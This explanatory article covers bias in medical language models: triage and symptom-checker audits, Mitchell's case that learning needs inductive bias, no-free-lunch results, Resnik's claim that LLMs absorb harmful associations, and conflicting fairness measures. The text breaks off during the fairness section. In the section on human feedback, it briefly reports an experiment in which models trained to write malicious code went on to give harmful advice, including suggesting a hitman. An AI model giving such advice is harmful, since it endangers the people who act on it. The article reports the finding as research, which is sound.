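# Why bias-free learning is impossible, and how to judge medical language models trained on uneven clinical data

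## What bias means in a medical language model

A large language model is a computer program that has learned from a very large amount of text to write things such as answers, summaries, letters and advice. Doctors, nurses and patients now use these programs for clinical work, and any model used this way is a medical language model, even if it wasn't built for medicine. People who call such a model biased usually mean that it serves some groups of patients worse than others. Statisticians and computer scientists also use "bias" for other things, including some that are harmless and one that is necessary for learning.

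In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) tested ChatGPT Health, the consumer service that OpenAI launched in January 2026. They described a 23-year-old with type 1 diabetes who was very thirsty, passed urine often and felt sick. Blood tests showed diabetic ketoacidosis, a build-up of acid in the blood that needs emergency care. The researchers gave ChatGPT Health these findings sixteen times, describing the patient as white in eight and Black in eight. They also varied the patient's sex, a friend's reassurance and obstacles such as poor insurance, but in the same way for both sets, so only race differed between them. The advice was less urgent than "go to the emergency department" in one of the eight answers for the white patient and four of the eight for the Black patient.

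This is weak evidence. With only eight answers per group, a split at least that uneven would occur by chance more than a quarter of the time even if race made no difference. Across the study's clear-cut cases, 17.0% of Black patients and 14.3% of white patients got advice that was not urgent enough, and the data are consistent with anything from about 8 percentage points fewer such errors for Black patients to 14 points more. So the study neither establishes a racial bias in ChatGPT Health nor rules out one large enough to matter. If the gap were real, several different faults could have produced it, introduced at different stages of building a model.

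### How a language model is made

In pretraining, the first stage of training, the program repeatedly predicts the next word or word fragment in a huge collection of text supplied by the developer. After each round of predictions, an automatic procedure adjusts the program's internal numbers, called parameters, to make the correct word slightly more likely. The parameters can end up encoding any pattern in the text about patients, whether sound or unsound.

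Fine-tuning trains a model further on a smaller set of examples of a specific task. In *Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage*, Aljohani, Ho and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, to sort children in an emergency department by urgency. They used 245 case descriptions curated by experts and 117,247 written by a language model, each of the latter paired with the urgency level a nurse had assigned.

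Developers then usually adjust the model with human feedback. People compare or score its answers, and further training makes the kinds of answers they prefer more likely. Young and Matthews (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, conjecture that this step teaches models to respond carefully when a prompt explicitly states the patient's race. They did not test this, but if they are right, stating race explicitly in a prompt is a poor way to test for racial bias.

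A hospital can also steer a trained model without further training by putting past cases into the prompt as examples. *From Promising Capabilities to Pervasive Bias* (Lee, Shang and colleagues, 2026) compared several ways of getting models to judge urgency and got the best overall results from prompts that included forty past cases similar to the new one. The decisions clinicians made in those cases then shape the model's answer, much as they would through fine-tuning.

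### What the models do

According to the American Medical Association's 2026 survey, 81% of physicians use AI in some form (Garewal, 2026, *U.S. Hospitals Race to Adapt as Generative AI Takes Hold*). Language models do a handful of jobs in medicine.

Triage means deciding who needs care first. Most American emergency departments use the Emergency Severity Index, which runs from level 1, for patients who need life-saving treatment immediately, to level 5, for non-urgent patients. Young and Matthews (2026) report in *EQUITRIAGE* that hospitals are piloting language models to help with triage. In diagnosis, the most familiar products are symptom checkers, which take a description of symptoms and return a ranked list of possible causes. Some, but not all, now run on language models. In *Sex-based diagnostic bias in AI symptom checkers*, Khan and Paasche-Orlow (2026) tested three symptom checkers,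 including Ada Health, which reports more than 15 million users.

Treatment is a newer and more closely supervised use. In October 2026, Utah approved a pilot in which an AI from Nolla Health writes initial prescriptions for acne, with three stages of physician review (Bruce, 2026, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*). The state added two more pilots at about the same time, one for prescription refills and one for care plans in pelvic floor therapy (ASCO AI in Oncology, 2026, *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions*).

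Notes and summaries probably account for more daily use than any of these. *Berta, an Open-Source, Modular AI Scribe for Clinical Documentation* (Mitchell, 2026) describes a program that drafts clinical notes, which are a heavy burden on emergency department doctors. *Implementation of large language models in electronic health records* (Yuksel, 2025) reports that 1,028 users at one European university hospital had 14,910 conversations in five months with an assistant inside the records system, mostly to find information and get help with documentation. Patients also use these models directly. ChatGPT Health has reached millions of people, and no clinician checks its answers before they act on them.

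A model can also show bias when it summarises notes, even though a summary recommends nothing. *Sex and gender in digital mental health* describes an experiment in which Rickman took 617 long-term-care records, changed only the pronouns and other gendered words, and had language models summarise both versions. Google's Gemma described cognitive decline and fracture risk objectively when the patient was a man, but softened the same facts into emotional sensitivity and anxiety when the patient was a woman. A doctor who read only Gemma's summary would therefore get a different picture of the same patient depending on the gender in the record. Meta's Llama 3 did not show this difference.

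### Uneven clinical data

The text and records used to train these models come from real health care, which reaches some people more than others and documents some better than others. People who never reach a hospital leave no hospital record. Clinical trials have enrolled far fewer women than men, as Khan and Paasche-Orlow point out, and *AI Triage in Primary Care* adds that developers' datasets often under-represent older adults. The data can also be geographically narrow. The *EQUITRIAGE* audit and the study by Lee and colleagues both draw on a database of about 425,000 emergency visits to a single Boston hospital. Among the people who do appear, some leave a full history and others a few words and an incomplete set of vital signs. A chart also records the clinician's judgement along with the patient's condition, and that judgement may have been poor. Young and Matthews, in their pain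 study, cite an emergency department where women reported pain similar to men's but got an opioid 45% of the time, against 56% for men. The chart shows what each patient received but doesn't indicate to a later reader or model that the treatment fell short.

### Five meanings of one word

Waters and Honenberger (2025), in *AI biases as asymmetries*, define bias as "violation of a contextually relevant symmetry standard", which covers both a loaded coin and an unfair triage decision. They argue that the world is asymmetric, so a system with no asymmetries would describe it wrongly. That seems right, and it is a good reason not to treat every use of the word "bias" as an accusation. But an evaluator who has found a gap like the one in the diabetes case needs to distinguish between kinds of bias, because the remedy depends on which one caused the gap.

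**Inductive bias** is anything, other than fit to the observed examples, that makes a learner prefer one generalisation to another. Suppose that in a small set of records, every patient with a heart attack was over 50 and had chest pressure, while all the others were younger and had none. "Heart attacks happen to people over 50" and "heart attacks come with chest pressure" fit these records equally well, but they give opposite answers for a new 42-year-old patient with chest pressure. The learner needs some other basis for choosing between them, perhaps a preference for simpler rules or something in the program's design. Without any inductive bias, it provably has no grounds for any answer about a patient outside its records. The choice of rule can also affect some groups more than others. Women are more likely than men to have a heart attack without chest pressure, so a learner that chooses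 the chest-pressure rule will miss a larger share of women's heart attacks than of men's.

**Statistical bias** is the systematic error of an estimate. If $\hat{\theta}$ is the estimate and $\theta$ the true value, the bias is $E[\hat{\theta}] - \theta$, where $E$ stands for the average over many repetitions. A thermometer that reads half a degree high has a bias of half a degree, and averaging a thousand readings will not remove it. Scatter around the average is a separate matter, which statisticians call variance. The two add up to the average squared error:

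$$E[(\hat{\theta} - \theta)^2] = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}$$

Statisticians sometimes accept a little bias when doing so greatly reduces variance. A model can also have low overall bias and still be biased for particular groups. If it overestimates men's risk by five points and underestimates women's by five, its overall bias is zero in a population that is half men and half women.

**Training-data skew** means that the text and records a model learns from contain less data on some patient groups than others, or cover them less fully. Its most direct effect is imprecision. Khan and Paasche-Orlow give the example of heart disease, where the shortage of data on women makes any statement about them less certain. More data on the underrepresented group can, in principle, correct this.

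**Label bias** is systematic error, differing by group, in what the record states about patients. More data of the same kind does not reduce it. A label is the answer that a learner has to reproduce, such as the urgency level a nurse wrote down. Lee and colleagues warn that the nurses' levels in the Boston database are "prone to mistakes". Such mistakes are only noise if they affect everyone alike, but they become label bias when they fall more heavily on one group. There is reason to think that some do. Young and Matthews, in *EQUITRIAGE*, collect evidence that emergency departments rate women with acute coronary syndrome (heart attacks and closely related conditions) as less urgent than men with equivalent symptoms. A model that matched such labels perfectly would be scored as completely accurate while repeating the error. Waters and Honenberger use the term more loosely, for any regular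 influence of a labeller's mood or culture, whether or not it disadvantages a group of people.

**Harmful bias** is a tendency in a model's output that disadvantages a group of patients without clinical reason. Of the five, only this one includes harm in its definition. Skewed data or biased labels may cause it, but they don't always, and it can appear even when the training data look sound. The evidence for it in current models is mixed. In *EQUITRIAGE*, Young and Matthews swapped the gender and first name of emergency patients and found that the urgency level changed in 9.9% of pairs for the most consistent of five models and in 43.8% for the least consistent. Only two of the five models clearly tended to give women less urgent levels, so a changed answer does not by itself show a disadvantage. In their pain study, the same two researchers tested 17 models on written cases and made 1,386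 comparisons between patients of different race or sex. No difference remained statistically significant after they corrected for the number of comparisons. Evaluators should therefore look for harmful bias in a particular model doing a particular task, because finding none in pain care is weak evidence that there is none in triage.

### Justified and unjustified differences

The definition of harmful bias covers only differences "without clinical reason". A justified difference is one in which the model's suggestions differ between groups because the groups differ in clinical need, risk or response to treatment. For example, a model may raise prostate cancer as a possibility for older men but not for women with the same urinary complaint, and training should not remove that difference.

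A difference is unjustified if it remains when everything clinically relevant is the same. Khan and Paasche-Orlow found an apparent example when they entered identical symptoms into the symptom checker Docus AI for "John" and "Jane", both in their forties. The symptoms were fatigue, jaw ache, upper back pain, nausea and shortness of breath, with no chest pain. Docus AI rated the probability of acute coronary syndrome as High for John and Moderate for Jane. It described immediate medical attention as crucial for John and prompt evaluation as important for Jane. John's report stated that the condition can cause such untypical symptoms "especially in males", and Jane's that it can present untypically "especially in women". Since the explanation changed to match the patient's sex, it cannot justify the lower estimate for Jane. However, the researchers ran each version only once, so a repeat might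 have given different results, and some of their other comparisons favoured Jane.

Many cases fall between the prostate and jaw ache examples. Lee and colleagues concede that a patient's sex may sometimes justify a different triage decision, yet they count every change of answer as bias because the Emergency Severity Index gives no separate rules for men and women. Aljohani and colleagues hold that race, language, insurance, income and housing should not change the urgency level unless they alter the severity of the illness or the history available. Deciding when that exception applies takes considerable judgement. For example, needing an interpreter doesn't make a patient sicker, but the nurse may learn less about what is wrong.

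No supplier can give a hospital a model without bias, because every learner has inductive bias. A supplier could meet a demand for identical answers whoever the patient is, but this would rule out the question about the prostate along with the lower estimate for Jane. The obvious alternative is for a hospital, regulator or patient to demand a model that treats groups of patients differently only when there is a clinical reason. It is hard to decide what counts as a clinical reason, and to check whether a given model meets this demand.

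## Why a learner with no bias cannot generalise

In his 1980 technical report *The Need for Biases in Learning Generalizations*, Tom Mitchell, a computer scientist then at Rutgers University, argued that a program with no inductive bias can't draw any conclusion about a case it hasn't already seen. His argument relies mostly on counting, and it would hold even if every medical record were complete and correct. In 2025 the linguist Philip Resnik made a separate claim, on quite different grounds, that language models must also pick up harmful bias.

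### Mitchell's argument

Suppose a program has to learn which patients have pneumonia from three yes/no findings: fever, cough and breathlessness. The findings can combine in 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 ways, so the program can tell apart only eight kinds of patient. A rule gives a yes or a no to each kind, which makes $2^8 = 256$ possible rules. A few are easy to put into words, such as "yes if the patient has both fever and cough", but most are arbitrary lists of yeses and noes.

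The set of rules that a learner can express is its language. An unbiased language contains all 256, so it excludes nothing in advance. Now give the learner five patients with a known diagnosis, which leaves three it has never met:

| Fever | Cough | Breathless | Pneumonia |
|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | no | no |
| yes | no | no | no |
| no | yes | no | no |
| yes | yes | no | yes |
| yes | yes | yes | yes |
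| no | no | yes | unknown |
| no | yes | yes | unknown |
| yes | no | yes | unknown |

Each diagnosis eliminates half of the rules still standing, so the count falls from 256 to 128, 64, 32, 16 and finally 8. Mitchell's name for the survivors is the version space: all the rules in the language that agree with every example so far. These eight can differ only on the three unseen patients, and there they differ in every possible way:

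| Unseen patient | Rule 1 | Rule 2 | Rule 3 | Rule 4 | Rule 5 | Rule 6 | Rule 7 | Rule 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breathless only | no | no | no | no | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Cough, breathless | no | no | yes | yes | no | no | yes | yes |
| Fever, breathless | no | yes | no | yes | no | yes | no | yes |

A learner with no preference among these rules can rely on an answer only if all the rules give it. They all agree on the five patients in the records, but for each of the other three, four rules give a yes and four give a no.

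The tie would occur with any number of findings and any set of examples. For every rule that fits the examples and predicts yes for a particular unseen patient, an unbiased language also contains a rule that is identical except that it predicts no for that patient. The examples don't include that patient, so they can't rule out one of these two rules without the other. Exactly half of the remaining rules therefore predict yes. With $m$ possible patients and $n$ of them diagnosed, $2^{m-n}$ rules remain, and $2^{m-n-1}$ of them predict yes for any particular unseen patient.

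Like a lookup table, this learner can diagnose a new patient only by repeating the diagnosis of an identical patient in its records. More data helps only by adding entries to the table, and medicine has far too many possible entries. Thirty yes/no findings can combine in more than a billion ways, so a million different records would cover less than 0.1% of the combinations. The learner would be left with a tie between diagnoses for all the rest.

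The learner could break ties by tossing a coin, but that is guessing. It could answer no because most of the five patients had no pneumonia, but then it assumes that unseen patients resemble the ones on file, which is an inductive bias. Utgoff and Mitchell write in *Acquisition of Appropriate Bias for Inductive Concept Learning* (1982) that a learner without an inductive bias does no better on new cases than random guessing.

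To get definite answers about the three unseen patients, someone has to restrict the rules the language can express. One option is to allow only checklists, where a patient counts as positive if every finding on the list is present. Of the eight possible checklists, only "fever and cough" fits the five records, and it gives a negative answer for all three unseen patients. Another option is to allow only rules that count findings. The only one that fits is "at least two", which gives a positive answer for the patient with cough and breathlessness and the one with fever and breathlessness. Both learners now generalise, but they disagree about two of the three patients, and the records give no reason to prefer either learner because both match them perfectly.

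Utgoff and Mitchell call a bias strong if it leaves few rules to consider, and appropriate if it leads to correct answers. Both learners have a strong bias, and which of them has an appropriate one depends on how pneumonia presents. New records can sometimes expose a wrong bias. If the next patient had a cough, breathlessness and no fever, and did have pneumonia, no checklist would fit the records. Utgoff and Mitchell proposed that a program should then extend its language. In their worked example, a program learning which integrals a certain method can solve needs the term "odd integer", which its language lacks. But they assume that the examples are labelled correctly. If a clinic tends to miss pneumonia in patients without fever, it will record that this patient did not have pneumonia, and the checklist will still fit the records.

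Montañez, Hayase and colleagues (2019), in *The Futility of Bias-Free Learning and Search*, extended Mitchell's result well beyond yes/no rules. They treat learning as a search for a target among many possible answers. If the target makes up a fraction $p$ of the possibilities, blind sampling finds it with probability $p$ on each try. They define bias as the amount by which the learner's average chance of success, over the datasets it might receive, exceeds $p$. They then prove that the share of datasets on which the learner's chance of success reaches some level $q$ is at most

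$$\frac{p + \text{bias}}{q}$$

If one answer in a thousand is right and the learner has no bias towards it, the learner can reach a success rate of one half on at most 0.2% of datasets. Another proof shows that a learner's biases towards all targets of the same size add up to zero, so a learner biased towards some answers must be biased against others.

### The no-free-lunch theorem

Mitchell showed that a learner needs some inductive bias. Wolpert (1996) proved in *The Lack of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms* that no single bias is best across all problems, if every possible problem counts equally. This is the "no free lunch" theorem for supervised learning, which is learning from examples that come with the right answer.

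In the pneumonia example, treat the eight surviving rules as equally likely to be the truth. Whatever a learner answers for the three unseen patients, it is right about all three under one rule, about two under three rules, about one under three rules, and about none under the last. That averages one and a half correct answers out of three. The checklist learner and the counting learner both get this score, and so would a learner that reversed every one of their answers. Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, do a similar count for bowls of oatmeal, with six of the eight possible kinds already tasted. They write the general result for yes/no questions as

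$$\mathbf{E}_{f \sim \mathcal{U}}\left[L_{\overline{S}}(A(S))\right] = \tfrac{1}{2}$$

where $A$ is any learner, $S$ is its set of examples, $L_{\overline{S}}$ is its error rate on cases outside that set, and the average runs over all possible true rules $f$ with equal weight.

Wolpert's own example is cross-validation, the standard way of choosing between learners. An analyst sets part of the data aside, tests each learner on it and keeps the best. "Anti-cross-validation" follows the same procedure but keeps the worst. Loosely speaking, there are as many possible problems where anti-cross-validation does better on unseen cases as there are where cross-validation does better.

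This result depends on counting every possible problem equally, so it gives hospitals no reason to pick the model that does worst on a test set. Sterkenburg and Grünwald point out that equal weighting amounts to assuming that the answer for an unseen case is a fair coin toss, however much data has come in. Learning is impossible in such a world, so all learners do equally badly there. Wolpert had written that he wasn't claiming that all algorithms are equivalent in practice, but he said it was up to users to show that the real world suits their favourite one. Sterkenburg and Grünwald reply that Wolpert has to justify weighting all problems equally, and they think he hasn't. They accept a weaker claim, which needs no weighting, that any learner working from data alone does badly on some problem on which another learner does well.

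Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, measure a dataset's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that could produce it. Random data almost never has a short description; at most one random string in 512 has a description ten or more bits shorter than the string itself. The real datasets they examined, both images and tables, compressed far more than random labels could. Neural networks, the kind of program behind language models, also favour simple patterns. GPT-3, an early large language model, gave exponentially higher probability to number sequences with shorter formulas. Untrained versions of the smaller GPT-2, with their parameters still at random starting values, also tended to produce simple, repetitive sequences. A language model therefore has an inductive bias before it is trained on any medical records.

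Goldblum and colleagues conclude that the no-free-lunch theorems should play no part in discussions of how to build models. This is a fair criticism of the equal weighting, but it doesn't help anyone who wants a learner without bias. They find that a preference for simple rules suits a great many real problems, and that preference is itself an inductive bias. Wolpert's later paper, *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020), expresses a learner's performance as a product of two lists of numbers that run over all possible true rules. Performance therefore depends on how well the learner's assumptions match the problems it meets, and both sides agree on this. The criticism doesn't affect Mitchell's argument either, because it relies on a unanimous vote, and weighting the voters differently doesn't change a unanimous result.

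### Small groups depend most on assumptions

A learner's assumptions matter most where it has the fewest examples, which in medical data often means particular groups of patients. If the pneumonia example also records whether the patient is over 75, there are 16 possible kinds of patient and 65,536 possible rules. Suppose the records include all eight kinds of younger patient but only two kinds of older patient, those with none of the findings and those with all three. These ten diagnoses leave $2^6 = 64$ rules, which agree about every younger patient but split 32 to 32 on each of the six kinds of older patient missing from the records. The learner therefore has to rely on its assumptions to diagnose those six kinds, but not to diagnose any younger patient.

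Older people with pneumonia often have no fever, so a learner can go wrong if it makes the obvious assumption that age makes no difference and copies its answers from younger patients to older ones. If "fever and cough" is the right rule for the young, the learner will answer no for a breathless 80-year-old with a cough and a normal temperature. It would still make no errors on younger patients, and if the test set contained few older ones, its overall accuracy would look excellent. If the learner instead assumed that age might matter in any way at all, it would have no answer for those six kinds of older patient.

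Real records contain many patients of each kind and plenty of noise, so the dependence on assumptions is usually a matter of degree. A standard statistical estimate shows how it works. Suppose a learner starts out expecting a condition in a share $\mu$ of patients and holds that expectation as firmly as if it had already seen $m$ patients. It then sees $n$ patients from a group, $s$ of whom have the condition. Its new estimate for the group is

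$$\hat{p} = \frac{s + m\mu}{n + m}$$

Suppose a learner's starting estimate is 10%, weighted as if it came from 50 patients. In a group of 5,000 where 2,000 have the condition, its new estimate is 39.7%, close to the observed 40%. In a group of 10 where 4 have it, the observed share is also 40%, but the estimate is only 15%. Staying near the starting estimate is reasonable because ten patients are weak evidence, and an estimate that followed them closely would vary widely from one sample to the next. But if the true share in the small group is 40%, the learner will underestimate that group's risk until it has more data, while its estimate for the large group is already nearly correct.

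Language models don't apply this formula, and nobody can measure the weight of their assumptions as a single number, but the same trade-off applies to them. An evaluator who knows that a group is rare in the training data should expect the model's answers about that group to be based largely on data from other patients, and check whether what holds for those patients also holds for the group.

### Resnik's argument about language models

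The inductive bias described so far does not involve prejudice, and a learner trained on flawless records would need it just as much as one trained on bad records. Resnik (2025), by contrast, claims in *Large Language Models Are Biased Because They Are Large Language Models* that any language model built in the current way will contain harmful biases, because of what it is built to do.

He starts from the training objective. A language model assigns probabilities to strings of words, and its developers want those probabilities to match the ones in human text. If $p_L(w)$ is the true probability of a string $w$ and $p_M(w)$ is the model's, the standard measure of mismatch is

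$$D(p_L \,\|\, p_M) = \sum_w p_L(w) \log \frac{p_L(w)}{p_M(w)}$$

which is zero only when the two match exactly. Developers can't compute this directly, since nobody knows the true probabilities, so in practice they minimise a closely related quantity, cross-entropy, on a huge sample of text. Resnik thinks a model could hardly do this well without also capturing much of what lies behind the text in the minds of its writers. That includes grammar and a rough grasp of physics, but also racial and gender stereotypes. In his words, "a lot of what's in people's heads sucks".

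The training objective gives the model no way to separate good patterns from bad ones. Resnik uses the word "nurse" as an example. A nurse is, by definition, a kind of healthcare worker. A nurse is also likely to wear blue at work, which isn't part of the word's meaning but is true, and anyone may use it to guess who is a nurse. It is also true that a nurse is likely to wear a dress to a formal occasion, but it would be wrong to guess from people's clothes at a party that the women are more likely than the men to be nurses. The model receives all of these facts in the same form, as patterns of words occurring together, so Resnik concludes that it has "no basis for distinguishing" among them.

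Medical text also mixes useful patterns with harmful ones. A model can learn from it that insulin lowers blood sugar and that gout is more common in men, a difference doctors may properly take into account. But if notes about women's chest pain mention anxiety more often than notes about men's, a model that learns this pattern may steer women away from heart tests. The medical case is harder than the nurse example because a patient's sex is relevant to only some decisions, and word counts don't show which.

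Developers do try to remove harmful patterns afterwards, mostly with human feedback. Resnik doubts that this can work, because the training deliberately keeps the new model close to the old one. In its usual form, the procedure adjusts the model to maximise

$$\mathbf{E}[r] - \beta \, D(p_{\text{new}} \,\|\, p_{\text{old}})$$

where $r$ is a score that predicts which answers people will prefer and $\beta$ sets the penalty for moving away from the original model. Without the penalty, a model can drift into gibberish that happens to score well. With it, the model keeps most of what it learned from text, including some of what the developers wanted to remove. Resnik adds that the feedback comes from a small number of people with biases of their own, and that norms change: in the 1930s people looked down on anyone who wore glasses. Nor can anyone see what the training has changed inside the model.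 He cites an experiment in which Betley and colleagues trained models to write malicious code and then found them giving harmful advice on unrelated subjects, including a suggestion to hire a hitman. He compares the whole effort to squeezing a balloon, which bulges somewhere else.

### How well Resnik's argument stands up

Resnik lists the main objections at the end of his paper. One is that he has no proof. He agrees, but says he has given a careful argument and that anyone who disagrees should offer a counter-argument or evidence. He won't accept a model's own answers as evidence, because a model can give favourable answers about a group and still rate people by their dialect. That is reasonable, but it makes his claim hard to refute. Stephen Downes, who writes about learning and technology, responded to the preprint that it was not clear to him that language models can't tell definitions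 from statistical generalisations, as Resnik argues.

Some evidence now supports him. Psychologists distinguish between properties a thing has because of what it is and properties that merely tend to go with it. "Ducks lay eggs" is the first sort, although drakes and ducklings don't. "Cars have radios" is the second, although people judge radios to be more common among cars than egg-laying is among ducks. *Failures and Successes to Learn a Core Conceptual Distinction* (2026) tested whether models trained on text reproduce this distinction in people's judgements, after allowing for how common each property is. Only the largest models in the study did. *Why Do LLMs Accept Generics?* (2026) had twelve models rate how characteristic such properties are. All twelve rated properties of the egg-laying sort higher overall, and seven still did in the hardest comparison, ducks against cars.

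These results count against Resnik's claim that models have "no basis for distinguishing", at least for definitions and accidental facts. Resnik rejects tests that ask models for ratings, but it would be odd for the distinction to appear so regularly if the models had no basis for it. The ratings of ducks and radios don't address the more important part of his claim, which concerns acceptable and unacceptable uses of a fact, such as whether a patient's sex should affect a triage decision.

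*Dual Debiasing* (Limisiewicz, Mareček and Musil, 2025) examined how Llama models internally store facts about gender, such as that a king is male, and gender stereotypes, such as that a salesperson probably is. In one 13-billion-parameter model, the facts were concentrated in a few strong components, while the stereotypes were spread over many weak ones. The researchers then edited the model to remove the stereotypes and keep the facts. In the edited layers, this erased about 99% of the link with stereotypes, but also between 54% and 69% of the link with factual gender. The influence of stereotypes on the model's choice of "he" or "she" fell by about half, and that of factual gender by about a third.

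So the two kinds of information can be partly separated, which is more than Resnik's argument would suggest. But people first had to decide which associations were legitimate. The researchers supplied 219 occupations as examples of stereotype and 13 pairs, such as king and queen, as examples of fact. The edit then only imperfectly reflected that decision.

Clinical studies have found similar results. *Elucidating Mechanisms of Demographic Bias in LLMs for Healthcare* (Ahsan, Sen Sharma and colleagues, 2025) found that information about a patient's gender is concentrated in the middle layers of the models it studied. Altering that information there could change a model's predictions, for example of a patient's risk of depression. Information about race was more spread out and harder to control. *Can SAEs reveal and mitigate racial biases of LLMs in healthcare?* (2025) used sparse autoencoders,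 which split a model's internal activity into separate features, and found features that respond to mentions of African-American ethnicity and also reveal problematic associations. This supports Resnik's view that models absorb such associations, but it also suggests where developers can look for them.

One result complicates his starting point that a model reproduces the patterns of its text. *A Computational Audit of Demographic Association Encoding in ClinicalBERT Language Predictions* (2026) examined a 2019 model trained on hospital notes. It compared the words the model associates with patients' race and gender against the patterns in the notes. Of the model's statistically significant associations, 65.6% contradicted the notes, and for Black patients the figure was 80%. ClinicalBERT is small and old, and it was trained on other text before the clinical notes, so some of the mismatch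 may come from that earlier text. Either way, an evaluator can't predict a model's biases by counting words in the hospital's own records, and unbiased notes wouldn't guarantee an unbiased model.

Another objection is that there is little evidence of harm outside the laboratory. Resnik searched the literature, asked experts and was surprised by how few systematic studies he found. Nearly all the evidence came from artificial tests. He replies that a drug with worrying laboratory results is delayed or reformulated before it is widely used, and that language models deserve similar caution. This is a convincing case for testing models before use, but it is weak support for his main claim. Worrying laboratory results don't show that a drug must do harm, and tests of language models have had mixed results. In the pain study by Young and Matthews, no difference between groups remained significant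 after correction.

On Language Log's *Stochastic parrots extended*, a blog post about Resnik's 2024 preprint, one reader asked how a model that is only as biased as the average person could add to the total amount of bias. In the preprint, Resnik answers that people have long experience of recognising and countering human bias but little idea what to expect from a language model. He also points out that designers can change a model. This is true, but it fits poorly with the fable that opens his paper, in which a scorpion stings because it is in its nature.

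Other readers defended using statistics about groups when the statistics are right. Resnik replied in the comments that even if people in some group default on loans more often, a bank that refuses an applicant on that basis alone ignores everything else it knows about the applicant. The bank uses $P(X \mid G)$, the probability given group membership, when it could use $P(X \mid G, A, B, C)$, which also includes the applicant's other characteristics. Similarly, a medical model may rely on a patient's age or sex even when test results are available. However, sex can still matter to the diagnosis after accounting for all the test results.

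Finally, Resnik's assumptions may not last. He assumes that a developer trains one general-purpose model on a vast, largely unselected body of text alone, and he accepts that his conclusion could change if this does. Several leading models, including Google's Gemini, already learn from images and sound as well as text. It isn't obvious that this helps, though, because pictures record the same society as the text does. Carefully selected training data would challenge his argument more directly, but someone would still have to select it well.

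Resnik gives good reason to think that training on human text will put some harmful associations into a model, and that the basic training objective won't remove them. He doesn't show that they must survive every later correction, or that they will affect a given decision about a patient.

### Inductive bias does not imply harmful bias

Every learner needs inductive bias, but that doesn't mean every medical model must harm some patients, because inductive bias is not the same as harmful bias. In the pneumonia example, the counting learner has a very strong inductive bias, yet it makes no mistakes about anyone, old or young, if "at least two findings" is the right rule for everyone. The same inductive bias will harm older patients if the right rule for them is different.

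Resnik avoids this mistake. He cites Mitchell for the point that bias is essential to learning, then says the real question is which biases count as harmful. He also tries to define harmful bias mathematically, by comparing a model's outputs with what they would be without information it shouldn't use. As printed, the formula mistakenly takes the reciprocal of the difference, so a model that completely ignored a patient's race would come out as infinitely biased. He presumably meant the difference itself, which is a sensible measure. His main argument doesn't depend on the formula.

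The confusion can also help suppliers. A company whose model rates women's heart attacks as less urgent could say that all models are biased, and that this is a mathematical fact. Mitchell's proof does not justify the model, because it shows only that a model needs some assumptions and gives no reason to choose the one behind these ratings.

Resnik's remedy is, in Mitchell's terms, more inductive bias. He told Maryland Today, in *To Make Better AI, Stop Tackling Problems ‘Whack-a-Mole’-Style, UMD Researcher Says*, that models need not start from "such a blank slate", and suggested giving meaning and factual truth a privileged place in how they learn. A model built this way would have stronger assumptions than today's models and, if he is right, fewer harmful ones. A hospital can therefore realistically demand less harmful bias, but it can't expect a model to pass every fairness test at once,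 because some tests conflict when disease rates differ between groups.

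## Why fairness measures conflict when disease rates differ

A second impossibility, separate from Mitchell's proof about learning, concerns results. If two groups of patients have different rates of a disease, a model that treats them equally by one reasonable measure will usually treat them unequally by another. This follows from counting right and wrong answers, so it applies equally to a nurse, a paper checklist, or a language model.

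### The measures

Suppose a model reads patients' notes and recommends a follow-up test for some patients. Once the hospital knows who had the condition, which can be hard to establish, an evaluator can calculate several rates for each group.

The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of patients with the condition to whom the model recommends the test. The model misses the condition in the rest. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of patients without the condition to whom the model recommends the test. Positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of patients recommended the test who have the condition. A patient who wants to know whether the model would notice an illness needs the TPR, while one who has just been told to have the test and wonders how worried to be needs the PPV.

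Calibration applies to models that predict a risk instead of a yes or no. If a model is calibrated, then in each group, 20% of the patients it puts at 20% risk have the condition. Otherwise, a doctor would have to interpret the same predicted risk differently for different groups.

### A worked example

In this example, groups A and B each have 1,000 patients. The base rate, the share who have the condition, is 20% in group A and 10% in group B. These are true rates, which can differ from recorded rates when doctors miss diagnoses. In both groups, the model finds 75% of the patients who have the condition, and 60% of its recommendations are correct.

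| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Have the condition | 200 | 100 |
| – model recommends the test | 150 | 75 |
| – model misses them | 50 | 25 |
| Don't have the condition | 800 | 900 |
| – model recommends the test | 100 | 50 |
| True positive rate | 150/200 = 75% | 75/100 = 75% |
| Positive predictive value | 150/250 = 60% | 75/125 = 60% |
| False positive rate | 100/800 = 12.5% | 50/900 = 5.6% |

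Healthy patients in group A are more than twice as likely to be sent for the test as healthy patients in group B, even though the model recommends it to two healthy patients for every three sick ones in both groups. Group A has twice as many sick patients, so twice as many of its healthy patients are sent for the test, and it has fewer healthy patients overall.

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, gives the general rule. If $p$ is the base rate, true positives make up a share $p \times \text{TPR}$ of the group and false positives a share $(1-p) \times \text{FPR}$. The ratio of false to true positives is also $(1-\text{PPV})/\text{PPV}$, by the definition of PPV. Putting these together gives

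$$\text{FPR} = \frac{p}{1-p} \times \frac{1-\text{PPV}}{\text{PPV}} \times \text{TPR}$$

If PPV and TPR are the same in both groups and $p$ is not, the false positive rates have to differ.

A developer can equalize the false positive rates only by creating a gap in another measure. Raising group B's false positive rate to 12.5% while keeping its true positive rate at 75% would cut its positive predictive value to 40%, so a recommendation would be less likely to be correct for group B than for group A. Lowering group A's false positive rate to 5.6% while keeping its positive predictive value at 60% would reduce the number of sick patients found in that group from 150 to 67, a third of the total.

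### The two theorems

Chouldechova was writing about criminal justice. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that COMPAS, a program that predicts whether defendants will reoffend, was biased against Black defendants: those who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as their white counterparts to be rated high risk. The company behind COMPAS replied that a high-risk rating was equally reliable for both groups. Both sides' figures were correct. In the data, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants had reoffended, so equally reliable ratings had to produce unequal error rates.

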